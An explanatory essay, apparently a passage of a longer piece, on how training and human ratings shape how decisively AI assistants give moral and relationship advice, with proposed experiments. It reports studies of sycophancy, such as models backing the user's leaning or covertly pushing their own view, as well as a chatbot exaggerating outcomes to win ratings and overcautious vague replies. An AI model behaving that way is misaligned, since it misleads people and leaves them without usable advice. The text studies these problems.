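If ratings favoured decisive advice and training magnified that preference, assistants should give verdicts more readily than people. They do when they must choose from a short list. When they write freely, their advice is often vaguer than a person's, and it varies with the developer and the subject.

### How readily assistants take a side

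In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked nine language models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol use and number of dependent relatives. The team took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier study of human judgement and gave each model the full set 60 times. In one version, the models could also choose to flip a coin.

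People chose the coin fairly often in most of the cases. The models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people. When the team replaced the coin with other ways of not deciding, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models rarely chose those either.

The models' answers also varied less. People went against the majority's choice in 17 per cent of their answers, while the figure for individual models ranged from 0.2 to 6 per cent. This comparison is harder to interpret, because 60 answers from one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would also put all its questions to a single system. Choosing the coin is better evidence of indecision, because each person who chose it declined to pick a patient.

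The researchers also made four smaller models less decisive by training them on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen the coin. None of the models had chosen it before this training, and all of them often did afterwards. However, more than 60 per cent of their coin flips came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. Training on people's own decisions can therefore teach a model some hesitation. Preference ratings usually can't do this in the same way, because they record which reply a rater liked better, not whether the rater would have hesitated over the dilemma.

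Newer models have since replaced the nine in the main experiment, and picking a patient from a list is very different from advising a patient. A model told to answer "A", "B" or "flip a coin" cannot be vague, but the ELEPHANT comparison found that models were far vaguer than people when giving open-ended advice.

A reply can also hedge and still tell the asker what to do. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies to questions about ambiguous social situations, 24 each from GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In 63, the model recommended an action that assumed one reading of the situation, although the evidence didn't settle which was right. Gemini did this in all 24 replies, GPT in 23 and Claude in 16. One user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it. Gemini said it would "lean more toward" one explanation, then recommended a direct but gentle conversation. Like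 "Weigh, then call", this reply gives decisive advice in hedged language.

### Whose verdict it is

An assistant that gives a clear verdict may be giving its own or repeating the user's. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, separated the two by asking six models 220 contested questions, with 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI.

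The team first made each model choose between two opposing answers, and treated its usual choice as the model's own position. In new conversations, a user then said which answer they leaned towards and asked for help thinking it through. Two AI judges scored how strongly each reply backed either answer. On the resulting scale, 4 means full support for the model's own position and −4 means full support for the opposite one. The team calculated two measures from each pair of scores:

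own influence = (a + b) ÷ 2

ask influence = (a − b) ÷ 2

Here a is the score when the user leans towards the model's position, and b is the score when the user leans against it. Suppose the model's position is that the woman should call her brother. If its reply scores 4 when she already wants to call him and 2 when she wants to cut him off, its own influence is 3 and its ask influence is 1, because it advises calling either way but less firmly when she disagrees. If the scores are 4 and −4, its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4, because it backs whatever she wants. A model that never takes a side has an own influence and an ask influence of 0.

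The table gives the results for public policy when the user had been asked about the issue and had no personal decision to make.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

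Grok and GPT-5.6 Terra both nearly always reached a verdict, but GPT mostly gave the user's, while Grok much more often gave its own. A count of clear verdicts would treat them as equally decisive. Sonnet and Muse also look alike in the table, but when the team forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 per cent. Muse seems to have been withholding firm answers that Sonnet mostly didn't have.

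When Pradhan and colleagues asked for the best argument for a given side, all six models produced close to full-strength arguments for either side, so these differences don't come from ability. The team concludes that each developer's training determines how strongly a model's answers push its own position.

The models pressed their own positions hardest on moral questions, more than four times as hard as on public policy. In one dilemma, an executive could secretly read a competitor's confidential plans before making an investment. Claude Sonnet 5 fully opposed using the information, whichever way the user leaned. So a model that avoids taking sides on student debt may still be quite firm about a moral choice.

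The models also deferred less when the user had to make the decision. Ask influence fell by half a point on average, while own influence stayed about the same. If the woman wrote about her own brother, she might get less agreement than someone who described the same quarrel as a topic for discussion.

Some of the replies looked more balanced than they were. When asked whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay, Sonnet offered to "stress-test" the user's view, whether the user was for or against asking. Both replies favoured Sonnet's own position, that asking is acceptable. Across the six models, 46 per cent of replies to users who disagreed with the model criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent of replies to users who agreed with it. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own. A rater could easily mistake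 such a reply for nuanced advice, since it discusses considerations and gives no verdict.

These results come from requests that were each worded only one way and always stated a leaning. The phrase "Help me think this through" also invites discussion, so the same models might give more verdicts to someone who simply asked what to do. AI judges did all the scoring, although the two judges agreed closely. Even so, the models differ too much to support a general claim that assistants are decisive or indecisive.

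### Leaving or repairing

An article in Mere Orthodoxy predicts in its headline that an AI asked for marriage advice will probably recommend divorce. It opens with Shao's chart of Reddit comments as evidence, but the chart doesn't measure what assistants say.

The most direct measurement suggests that assistants lean away from decisive advice. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral's Ministral 8B, DeepSeek v3.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models saw only the text of each post, with no instruction to answer like a Reddit user. Van Nuenen compared each reply with the post's most upvoted comment of at least 200 characters, using lists of words and phrases to detect hedging, sympathy and advice to leave the relationship.

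In one post, a man who had saved for eight years resented having to pay for a house he would share with his girlfriend. The top commenter told him to break up with her because she deserved someone better. A model thanked him for sharing his feelings and gave a numbered list that included "Open Communication".

That contrast was typical. In the Reddit comments, language urging or permitting action outnumbered validating language by about five to one. In the models' replies, validating language was about four times as common as language about action. The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as people did, so they seemed to detect the same problems, but they were much less likely to advise the person to act on them.

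Van Nuenen then looked at 153 posts on which at least 70 per cent of the qualifying comments used language about leaving. Many described abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety. The models recommended leaving about half as often as the top comments did. The gap between the two grew as the cutoff for agreement rose, from 0.17 when half the comments had to favour leaving to 0.34 when 80 per cent did. If caution about unclear situations explained the models' reluctance, the gap should have shrunk.

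Part of that growth comes from choosing posts because commenters said "leave", which guarantees a high rate among commenters. If two equally harsh groups had read the same posts, and van Nuenen had selected the posts on which the first group was most united in saying "leave", the second group would also have looked milder. Selection alone probably doesn't explain a difference this large, but the figures exaggerate how much the models' caution increases as a case becomes clearer.

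The comparison also depends on an unusually harsh standard. Van Nuenen chose the forum because its voters reward directness and advice to leave, and expects its advice to be more extreme than what friends or family would say. Half of Reddit's rate of recommending leaving might be close to a counsellor's rate, or still above it. The four models were small and cheap, and word lists can misread sentences like "I wouldn't leave over this". Two people also compared 50 pairs of human and AI advice. In all 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how far the advice favoured leaving, they agreed on which reply favoured it more. This shows that people can recognise the difference, but not how accurately the word lists detect it.

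These models recommended leaving less often than Reddit's voters did, and more often suggested reflection, conversation and therapy. That doesn't rule out harsh advice from other assistants or in longer conversations. In real conversations that Anthropic studied, Claude occasionally told people they must leave a partner.

In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied romantic advice from two newer models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 300 problems about jealousy, communication, commitment and similar matters, and worded each in eight ways. After the first reply, they asked "Are you sure?" and recorded the second reply. They scored whether each reply was indirect in ELEPHANT's sense, meaning vague instead of clear, but did not count how often the models recommended leaving or repairing the relationship.

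Both the researchers and AI models scored the replies. The table shows the share of replies each scorer rated as indirect, averaged over the eight wordings.

| Scorer | GPT-5 Mini, first reply | GPT-5 Mini, after "Are you sure?" | Gemini 3 Flash, first reply | Gemini 3 Flash, after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 68% | 54% | 31% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 45% | 19% | 19% |
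| Claude 3 Haiku | 97% | 91% | 97% | 94% |

According to the researchers, GPT-5 Mini was about twice as indirect as Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the two AI scorers rated the models' first replies as almost equally indirect, but the two scorers' ratings were very far apart. Their ratings also differed on whether the follow-up question made GPT-5 Mini clearer or vaguer. Any figure for how decisive assistants are could change just as much with a different scorer, including figures from the larger studies that rely on a single AI model to label replies.

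Choi and colleagues also told the models to keep their replies under 100 tokens, which may have made the replies blunter than usual. Wording seemed to matter in some cases, although the grammatical form of the request had no systematic effect on sycophancy overall. The researchers scored GPT-5 Mini as indirect in 79 per cent of its first replies when users only described how they felt, and in 59 per cent when users ended with a demand such as "Tell me if I should stop feeling this way".

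Whether advice favours leaving is also a poor measure of its quality. *I'm Thinking of Ending Things* (Ungless and Sastry, 2026) examined real conversations in which people asked AI models for support during a break-up. It found that the advice put people at risk, especially those trying to leave a violent partner, and recommended that companies work with specialists in partner violence. For someone leaving a violent partner, a firm "leave him tonight" could be as harmful as a suggestion to talk things over, because safety depends on how and when the person leaves.

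### Which stage of training is responsible

Assistants that hedge and suggest therapy do not fit the hypothesis. But assistants go through several stages of training, and ratings might have made their advice firmer while something else had a larger effect in the opposite direction. To find out, researchers need to compare copies of the same model from before and after the ratings were used.

Yang and colleagues had such copies for three small model families, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers publish a version after each main training stage: text prediction, instruction tuning on examples of good answers, and preference training on pairs of replies. The team tested each version for three kinds of sycophancy: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image in advice.

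By the end of instruction tuning, every model family already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After instruction tuning, the largest single increase in agreement with users' opinions came in OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

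Sycophancy is different from decisiveness, because a model can flatter someone with either a firm verdict or a vague one. But the team also used ELEPHANT's measure of indirect replies. The table shows how the share of these replies changed for general requests for advice and for Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

| Model and type of request | Text prediction only | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
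|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3, general advice | 20% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| OLMo 3, general advice | 35% | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Tülu 3, general advice | 31% | 90% | 94% | 94% |
| SmolLM3, poster in the wrong | 4% | 73% | 69% | 70% |
| OLMo 3, poster in the wrong | 8% | 66% | 84% | 87% |
| Tülu 3, poster in the wrong | 7% | 67% | 83% | 83% |

For comparison, people's replies were indirect 19 per cent of the time for general advice and 4 per cent for the Reddit posts.

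Most of the indirectness had appeared by the end of instruction tuning. The increase is somewhat exaggerated because many of the earliest replies were incoherent. Counting only coherent replies raises the figures in the first column to between 37 and 59 per cent for general advice, but to no more than 12 per cent for the Reddit posts. SmolLM3 was also trained on reasoning before instruction tuning, so its whole increase can't be attributed to the example answers.

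Preference training made little difference to general advice. On the Reddit posts, it made two model families considerably more indirect and one slightly less so. If the preference pairs had rewarded firm verdicts, indirectness should have fallen after this training, but the largest drop was about four points.

This is evidence against the hypothesis, but it doesn't directly test the effect of human ratings. Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o rate replies to build its preference pairs, so the pairs reflect GPT-4o's ratings more than people's. Developers also often use stronger AI models to write the examples for instruction tuning. Those models have had preference training too, so human ratings could have shaped the examples indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect such an influence because the stronger models' training recipes are secret.

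The preference data leaned towards sycophancy. Each model had a pattern of internal activity that accompanied sycophantic answers, and in all three model families the preferred replies activated it more than the rejected ones. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many examples during instruction tuning as during preference tuning, and those examples activated the pattern to a broadly similar degree. The preference data may therefore have had little effect beyond that of instruction tuning.

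An earlier study of moral choices also traces a bias to the training that follows text prediction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models favoured doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however a dilemma was worded. A model with this bias might tell the woman "no" both when she asked whether to stop speaking to her brother and when she asked whether to keep in touch with him.

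The team compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that these biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. That training usually includes both example answers and preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't show which of them was responsible. A bias towards inaction is also compatible with firm advice, because a plain "no" is decisive in form even when it recommends leaving things as they are.

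Pradhan and colleagues' experiments inside the three models with published weights suggest what training might be changing. In each model, the team could tell from internal activity whether the model's position agreed with the user's, even in Ministral, which almost always went along with the user on policy. When the team suppressed the signal of disagreement on moral questions, replies that had pushed the model's position moved towards the user's. Suppressing it had almost no effect when the model was arguing an assigned side.

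The models therefore seem to form a position in every kind of conversation, and training seems to affect how much of it appears in the reply. If so, ratings could make an assistant sound more or less decisive without changing which option it favours. But the experiment doesn't show which stage of training has this effect, and ratings are only one possible cause.

### Rules that developers write

Developers also decide in advance how their assistants should handle personal questions. In August 2025, OpenAI described a new behaviour for important personal decisions. If someone asks a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons, rather than give an answer. Under that rule, "Weigh only" would be a better reply to the woman than "Weigh, then call", even if every rater preferred the second.

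OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, also tells them not to pursue their own agenda by steering users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks it to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and, by default, not to volunteer opinions on heated political issues. But it tells Claude to avoid being deliberately vague. A model that followed the constitution could tell the woman plainly that silence seems a mistake and still leave the decision to her.

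Some of the behaviour researchers have measured fits these documents. Claude Sonnet 5 reached no verdict in most of its policy replies, as expected from Anthropic's rule about political opinions, and it was much firmer on moral dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour fits less well, because it usually backed whichever policy the user favoured, possibly as a result of avoiding an agenda of its own.

OpenAI's rule about break-ups can't explain the caution that van Nuenen found. GPT-4.1-nano came out in April 2025, four months before the company announced the rule, and the other three models came from different developers. Yang and colleagues' small open models were also indirect. These models may have learned to be indirect from example answers written by larger assistants, in which case one company's rules or ratings could affect models that other organisations train.

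Rules and ratings are also hard to separate within a single company. OpenAI told the contractors who rated InstructGPT's replies to reward epistemic humility, and Anthropic had a copy of Claude grade relationship advice against its written principles. In both cases, the judgments partly reflected the developer's instructions. If an assistant trained on such judgments declines to tell the woman what to do, its caution may come from those instructions, even though it learned that caution through ratings.

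## How to test for the bias and correct it

No published study seems to have asked people to choose between moral advice that differs only in how decisive it is. An experimenter could do this with the case of the woman and her brother by writing replies that vary in whether they recommend anything, whether they mention reasons on both sides, how confident they sound, which way they lean, and how long they are.

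The table starts with one reply and changes one feature at a time. All the replies except the last have 13 words.

| What changes | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting reply) | Call him this week. One missed birthday does not justify losing a brother. |
| No recommendation | One birthday is a small thing beside a whole lifetime with a brother. |
| Both sides | Call him this week. Your anger is fair, but he's still your brother. |
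| Hedged tone | Maybe call him this week. One birthday may not justify losing a brother. |
| Leans towards leaving | Stop speaking to him. You deserve a rest from being let down again. |
| Twice as long | Call him this week. One missed birthday does not justify losing a brother. Pick an evening when you have time to talk, and ring him then. |

Combining the two versions of each feature in every possible way gives 32 replies. Long replies are then firm exactly as often as short ones, so a preference for length can't be mistaken for a preference for firmness. But changing one feature always changes something else too. Here, the extra words in the long replies add a practical tip, which raters may like for its own sake. Several people should therefore each write their own set of replies.

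Replies that favour leaving should also be as well argued as replies that favour repair. *MoReBench* (2025) offers a way to check this, with 1,000 moral dilemmas that each have at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, written by experts in moral philosophy. To test whether the criteria favoured particular conclusions, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. Chance could easily explain that difference, although a test on 30 cases could miss a small bias.

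This check would need longer versions of the brother replies, because a 13-word reply can't meet many of 20 criteria. The check also can't equalise everything, because a reply that considers both sides will usually meet more criteria than one that doesn't, and that is part of what makes it nuanced.

Both askers and onlookers should rate the replies. The askers would be people with a similar quarrel of their own, who say beforehand what they are inclined to do. The onlookers would read a stranger's message. In half the messages the woman should be angry, and in the other half she should miss her brother. If she were always angry, advice to leave would always agree with her. The test then couldn't show whether raters liked the advice itself or liked that it agreed with her.

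### Which coefficient answers which question

Each rater sees two replies, A and B, and picks the better one. A regression then estimates how much each feature contributes to the choice:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β₁V + β₂S + β₃C + β₄D + β₅L + β₆G)

As before, σ turns a total into a probability. Each capital letter is A's value minus B's, so V is 1 if only A makes a recommendation, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both or neither do. The constant α measures any tendency to choose the reply that comes first.

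| Coefficient | Feature | What a positive value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| β₁ | V: makes a recommendation | Raters want to hear what to do |
| β₂ | S: gives reasons on both sides | Raters like competing considerations |
| β₃ | C: sounds confident | Raters reward a firm tone |
| β₄ | D: leans towards leaving | Raters favour leaving over repair |
| β₅ | L: is the longer reply | Raters reward length |
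| β₆ | G: fits the asker's inclination | Raters reward agreement |

If raters prefer decisive, simple advice, β₁ should be positive and β₂ negative. A positive β₃ alone would show only that they like a confident manner. The experimenter could also add a term for replies that weigh both sides and make a recommendation, to test whether the recommendation makes up for the extra complexity. Estimating the coefficients separately for askers and onlookers would show whether the two groups have different preferences.

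An average can hide disagreement among raters, so Movva and colleagues allowed each rater a separate coefficient. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred lists to paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Similarly, a β₂ near zero could mean that raters don't care about hearing both sides, or that half strongly like it and half strongly dislike it.

### How many ratings it would take

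Suppose raters choose the reply with a recommendation 54 per cent of the time, when everything else is equal. This is about the leaning that definitive answers enjoy on Reddit, and it corresponds to a β₁ of 0.16. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling 54 from 50 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the experimenter needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46))² ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,220

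comparisons. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and reflect the two chosen risks, and 0.04 is the difference to detect.

Only comparisons in which the feature differs count towards the 1,220. If the experimenter pairs the 32 replies at random, any one feature differs in about half the pairs, so the experiment needs roughly 2,400 comparisons. The same comparisons can be used to test every feature. To detect a four-point difference between askers and onlookers, each group needs to make about 2,450 comparisons in which the feature differs.

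The calculation also treats every comparison as independent, but one person usually makes many. The sample must then grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, and ρ measures how alike one rater's choices are. With 20 comparisons each and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which raises the number of comparisons required from 1,220 to about 2,380. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the formula to raters who share working conditions. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a ρ of 0.1, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

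The experiment also reuses dilemmas. If ρ is 0.02 for ratings of the same dilemma, that dilemma counts as at most 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 independent comparisons, however many people rate it. The experimenter would need at least 25 dilemmas even with unlimited raters. These values of ρ are invented, and a pilot study would have to estimate the real ones. But the brother dilemma alone could never show how people rate moral advice in general.

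### Telling a bias from a sound preference

If raters turn out to prefer verdicts, the next step would be to test whether they still do after more thought and with better information. The experimenter could randomly assign raters to four groups. One would choose immediately, one after waiting a day and rereading, one after reading the brother's side, and one after learning how things turned out. Separate groups are better than asking the same people four times, because people may stick to their first choice.

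If β₁ stayed the same in all four groups, that would suggest raters have good reason to want a recommendation, or at least sincerely want one. If it shrank after a day, ease of reading or tone probably influenced the quick ratings. If it shrank only after raters saw the brother's account, they had been trusting a one-sided story.

The group that waits shouldn't write down its reasons, because doing so led women in the poster experiment to make choices they later regretted. Raters should also read a mixture of excuses from the brother, some good, such as being in hospital, and some bad, such as being at the pub. If he was always in hospital, advice to call would look wiser than advice to leave.

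The best evidence on ratings given after an outcome is still the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which buyers became much less satisfied with one chatbot once they learned what they had bought. The researchers also scored how well people did. Buying nothing scored 0, a product that failed the buyer's requirement scored −1, and one that met it scored up to 1, depending on the price. Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, while customers of the one trained on feedback after a simulated outcome averaged 0.43.

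According to Liang and colleagues, the difference arises because someone who rates a reply immediately must predict how things will turn out, and the reply itself influences that prediction. A chatbot can get a better rating by making the outcome sound better than it will be. If the rater sees a simulated outcome first, exaggerating no longer improves the rating. The researchers argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's claims don't affect it.

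That argument doesn't remove the simulator's own errors, which matter more in advice about families than in advice about televisions. A simulator that always predicted a warm conversation would teach the assistant to recommend phoning, and one trained on Reddit posts about brothers might teach it to advise against phoning. Liang and colleagues caution that complicated situations with many stages may need a more adaptive simulation.

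Real outcomes would be more convincing. The experimenter could randomly give undecided askers one kind of advice or the other and question them six months later, much as Levitt did with coin tosses. Comparing the two groups would show the average difference in outcomes, though no single asker would learn how the other choice would have gone. The experimenter should also question the brothers and exclude anyone at risk of violence.

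### Ratings that change by themselves

Some ratings would differ between the quick group and the slower ones only because raters are inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues measured this inconsistency in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

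The less consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. For 18.6 per cent of requests, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. Raters' backgrounds and opinions barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

Consistent raters are not necessarily better raters. Someone who gives nearly everything a 95 will look very consistent, which may partly explain the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model. In the brother experiment, it would be safer to keep every rater, show each one a few pairs twice in reversed order, and report the results with and without the inconsistent raters.

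Random answers would make a preference look smaller without creating one. If a fifth of the choices were coin tosses, a true preference of 55 per cent would appear as 54 per cent. An influence that many raters share is a bigger problem because it can create a preference that more ratings won't remove.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress is such an influence. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that validate feelings immediately, with few hedges and little redirection towards practical help. If 20 per cent of ratings came from strained raters, and strain raised their preference for such replies by 15 percentage points, the overall preference would rise by 3 points and the gap in reward would widen by about 0.12. In the earlier worked case, with a penalty of 0.1, that increase would more than triple the odds of the validating reply.

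They propose an audit that looks for drift in ratings as raters work longer or see more distressing material. The proposal has no data behind it yet, and the evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent content, not from people who compare assistants' replies. Validation is also different from a verdict, since "You have every reason to be angry" gives the woman no advice about what to do. Still, the brother experiment could test the idea with little extra work by recording how long each rater had been working and checking whether β₃ or β₆ rises towards the end of a session.

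### Changing the labels or training the raters

A company that found a bias could correct the ratings before training a reward model on them. Movva and colleagues tried this on ratings from Chatbot Arena, where visitors often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. They found the pairs of answers where this pattern was strongest and swapped the winner and the loser. After 1,000 swaps, a small reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The model's results on other subjects, such as mathematics, hardly changed.

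Swapping labels works when someone can say which ones are wrong. A company can decide that an assistant shouldn't help with a crime, but it has no authority to decide whether the woman should phone her brother. Changing the weight of each rating is gentler because it doesn't reverse anyone's choice. If replies with a recommendation won 54 of 100 otherwise equal comparisons, counting each of those wins as 0.85 of a rating would cancel the advantage. Like the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derive, this assumes the advantage was undeserved.

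Another possible correction is to train raters before they choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare routes in a simple delivery game. They taught one group to judge a route by the points it collected and another to judge it by how far it fell short of the best possible play. Each group had only ten people, but both followed the rule they had learned more closely than untrained raters did.

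The training carried over only partly. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a new game with a spaceship, the points rule still influenced their choices, but the harder rule had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect the harder rule tired people out. Rewording the question, which takes almost no effort, also changed people's choices in some cases.

A company could similarly teach raters to ask what the brother might say before they choose. But moral advice has no points to count, so the training would teach the company's own view of good advice, which could skew the ratings. InstructGPT's raters, for example, were told to value humility and may have rewarded too much hedging as a result. And if raters are supposed to represent the public, they can't do so after being trained to agree with the company.

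### Scoring the reasoning

Another approach is to reward good reasoning, whatever verdict it reaches. An AI judge could check each reply against a list of criteria like the one in *MoReBench*. For that list, 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria and gave each a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something seriously harmful. For the brother dilemma, one criterion might be whether the reply points out that the woman doesn't know why he stayed away.

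This is slow and expensive to set up because each dilemma needs its own criteria, but the checking can be cheap. In a test against human experts, GPT-5 scored 77.5 out of 100 as a judge and cost $156, while the freely available gpt-oss-120b scored 76.3 for less than $2. Longer texts have more chances to meet a criterion, so *MoReBench* also reports scores divided by a model's average length. Single replies shouldn't be adjusted this way, because it would multiply the score of "Cut off", which is 71 characters long, by about 14.

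Rewarding arguments can also make a model more decisive without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Gemma model write eight arguments about each dilemma in a set, compare them in pairs, and learn from its own choices of the better argument. The model judged reasonably well. On a separate set of arguments where people had a strong preference, it agreed with them 93 per cent of the time, counting only the choices that didn't depend on the order of the arguments.

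| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the asker's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "though" less often. Its answers also became more consistent, but it was as likely as before to tell both people in a quarrel that they were right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that a model can become more consistent without judging any better.

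Their choice of dilemmas may have encouraged this. They took 156 conflicts from classic novels and used a logic program to discard any in which a person could fulfil both duties, so the model never practised on a problem with a good compromise. The woman's problem has one, because she can phone her brother and tell him that he hurt her. Criteria written by experts might also reward different habits from those rewarded by a model's own judgments of arguments, but this has not been tested.

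### Keeping the disagreement

All these corrections still give each reply a single score. *Diverging Preferences* found that raters disagreed about more than 30 per cent of the pairs in two datasets, and that matters of taste or an unclear request contributed to over 75 per cent of the disagreements. The researchers trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each reply. These models distinguished disputed pairs from agreed ones better than single-score models did, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

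Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, kept the single score but had an AI model judge each pair of answers ten times. Training pushed the two answers' scores further apart when the ten judgements agreed than when they were split. On questions with several good answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The whole test used only 150 pairs, and simulated disagreement may not match disagreement among people.

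More recent methods model disagreement among raters in greater detail. The reward models in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) can predict several separate clusters of scores, and they do so more often when human raters are divided. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a classifier that learns each rater's moral perspective. The classifier requires the rater's identity, which is usually unknown in practice, and the paper leaves open how to combine the perspectives into one answer.

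That last problem is the main drawback, because an assistant still has to choose a reply. Suppose half the raters give "Cut off" 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 2, while everyone gives "Weigh, then call" 5. "Cut off" has the higher average, at 5.5, so an assistant trained on averages would learn to prefer it. A rule that subtracted points for disagreement would favour "Weigh, then call", but it would also favour a bland reply that nobody minds over a firm one that some people badly need.

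### Why calibration rewards don't carry over

For factual questions there is a neat way to discourage false confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with every answer and trained it on this reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90 per cent confidence and 0.25 at 50 per cent. A right answer gains 0.99 points at 90 per cent confidence and 0.75 at 50 per cent. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* stresses that needless doubt also lowers the score.

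If the model is right with probability p and states confidence q, raising q changes the expected reward at a rate of 2(p − q). The expected reward is therefore highest when the model's stated confidence equals its actual chance of being right. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with this method and 0.37 with ordinary training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1 per cent with this method and 63.0 per cent with ordinary training.

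The formula requires c, which nobody knows for most moral advice. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged which action was preferable in 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two of them agreed only 65 to 69 per cent of the time. A developer could use the majority's answer as c, but the model would then learn to predict what most people think. A confidence of 65 per cent would mean that 65 per cent of people agree, not that the advice has a 65 per cent chance of being right.

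Some parts of moral advice are easier to check. The same three people agreed almost perfectly on what would be best for one person described in each dilemma. Advice also often includes predictions, such as that the brother will answer the phone or that the two will still be in touch in a year. Developers could train an assistant to give well-calibrated probabilities for these predictions. The woman would still have to decide how much her relationship with her brother matters to her.

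### When a correction goes too far

A company that penalised verdicts could easily end up with an assistant that tells users family relationships are complex and only they can decide. *MoReBench* found a similar pattern in the written reasoning of two Claude models from 2025, which tended to discuss the considerations in a detached way and recommend a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps. Claude Opus 4.1 met 82.5 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harm but only 32.3 per cent of those for helping someone act. GPT-5-mini met 85.5 and 71.1 per cent, so a model can be cautious and still give useful advice.

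De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found another form of the problem. They showed the model four worked examples chosen to improve its answers, rather than training it. The model then sided with the storyteller less often, but it also labeled 32 of 587 clear-cut moral questions impossible to resolve, up from 5.

Evasive advice does the most damage when the answer is clear. Someone whose partner is violent may need to hear that they are in danger and whom to call, and a balanced list of considerations could lead them to stay longer. Any test of a correction should therefore include cases where a good adviser would be firm, and measure how often the corrected assistant is still firm. Testers should also ask people a few days after they receive the advice whether they knew what to do next.

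The regression can help keep a correction narrow. If raters marked down replies that gave both sides, but they had good reason to want a recommendation, a developer should reward replies for giving both sides and leave the reward for recommendations unchanged. That would raise the score of "Weigh, then call" but not of "Family relationships are complex", which doesn't give either side.
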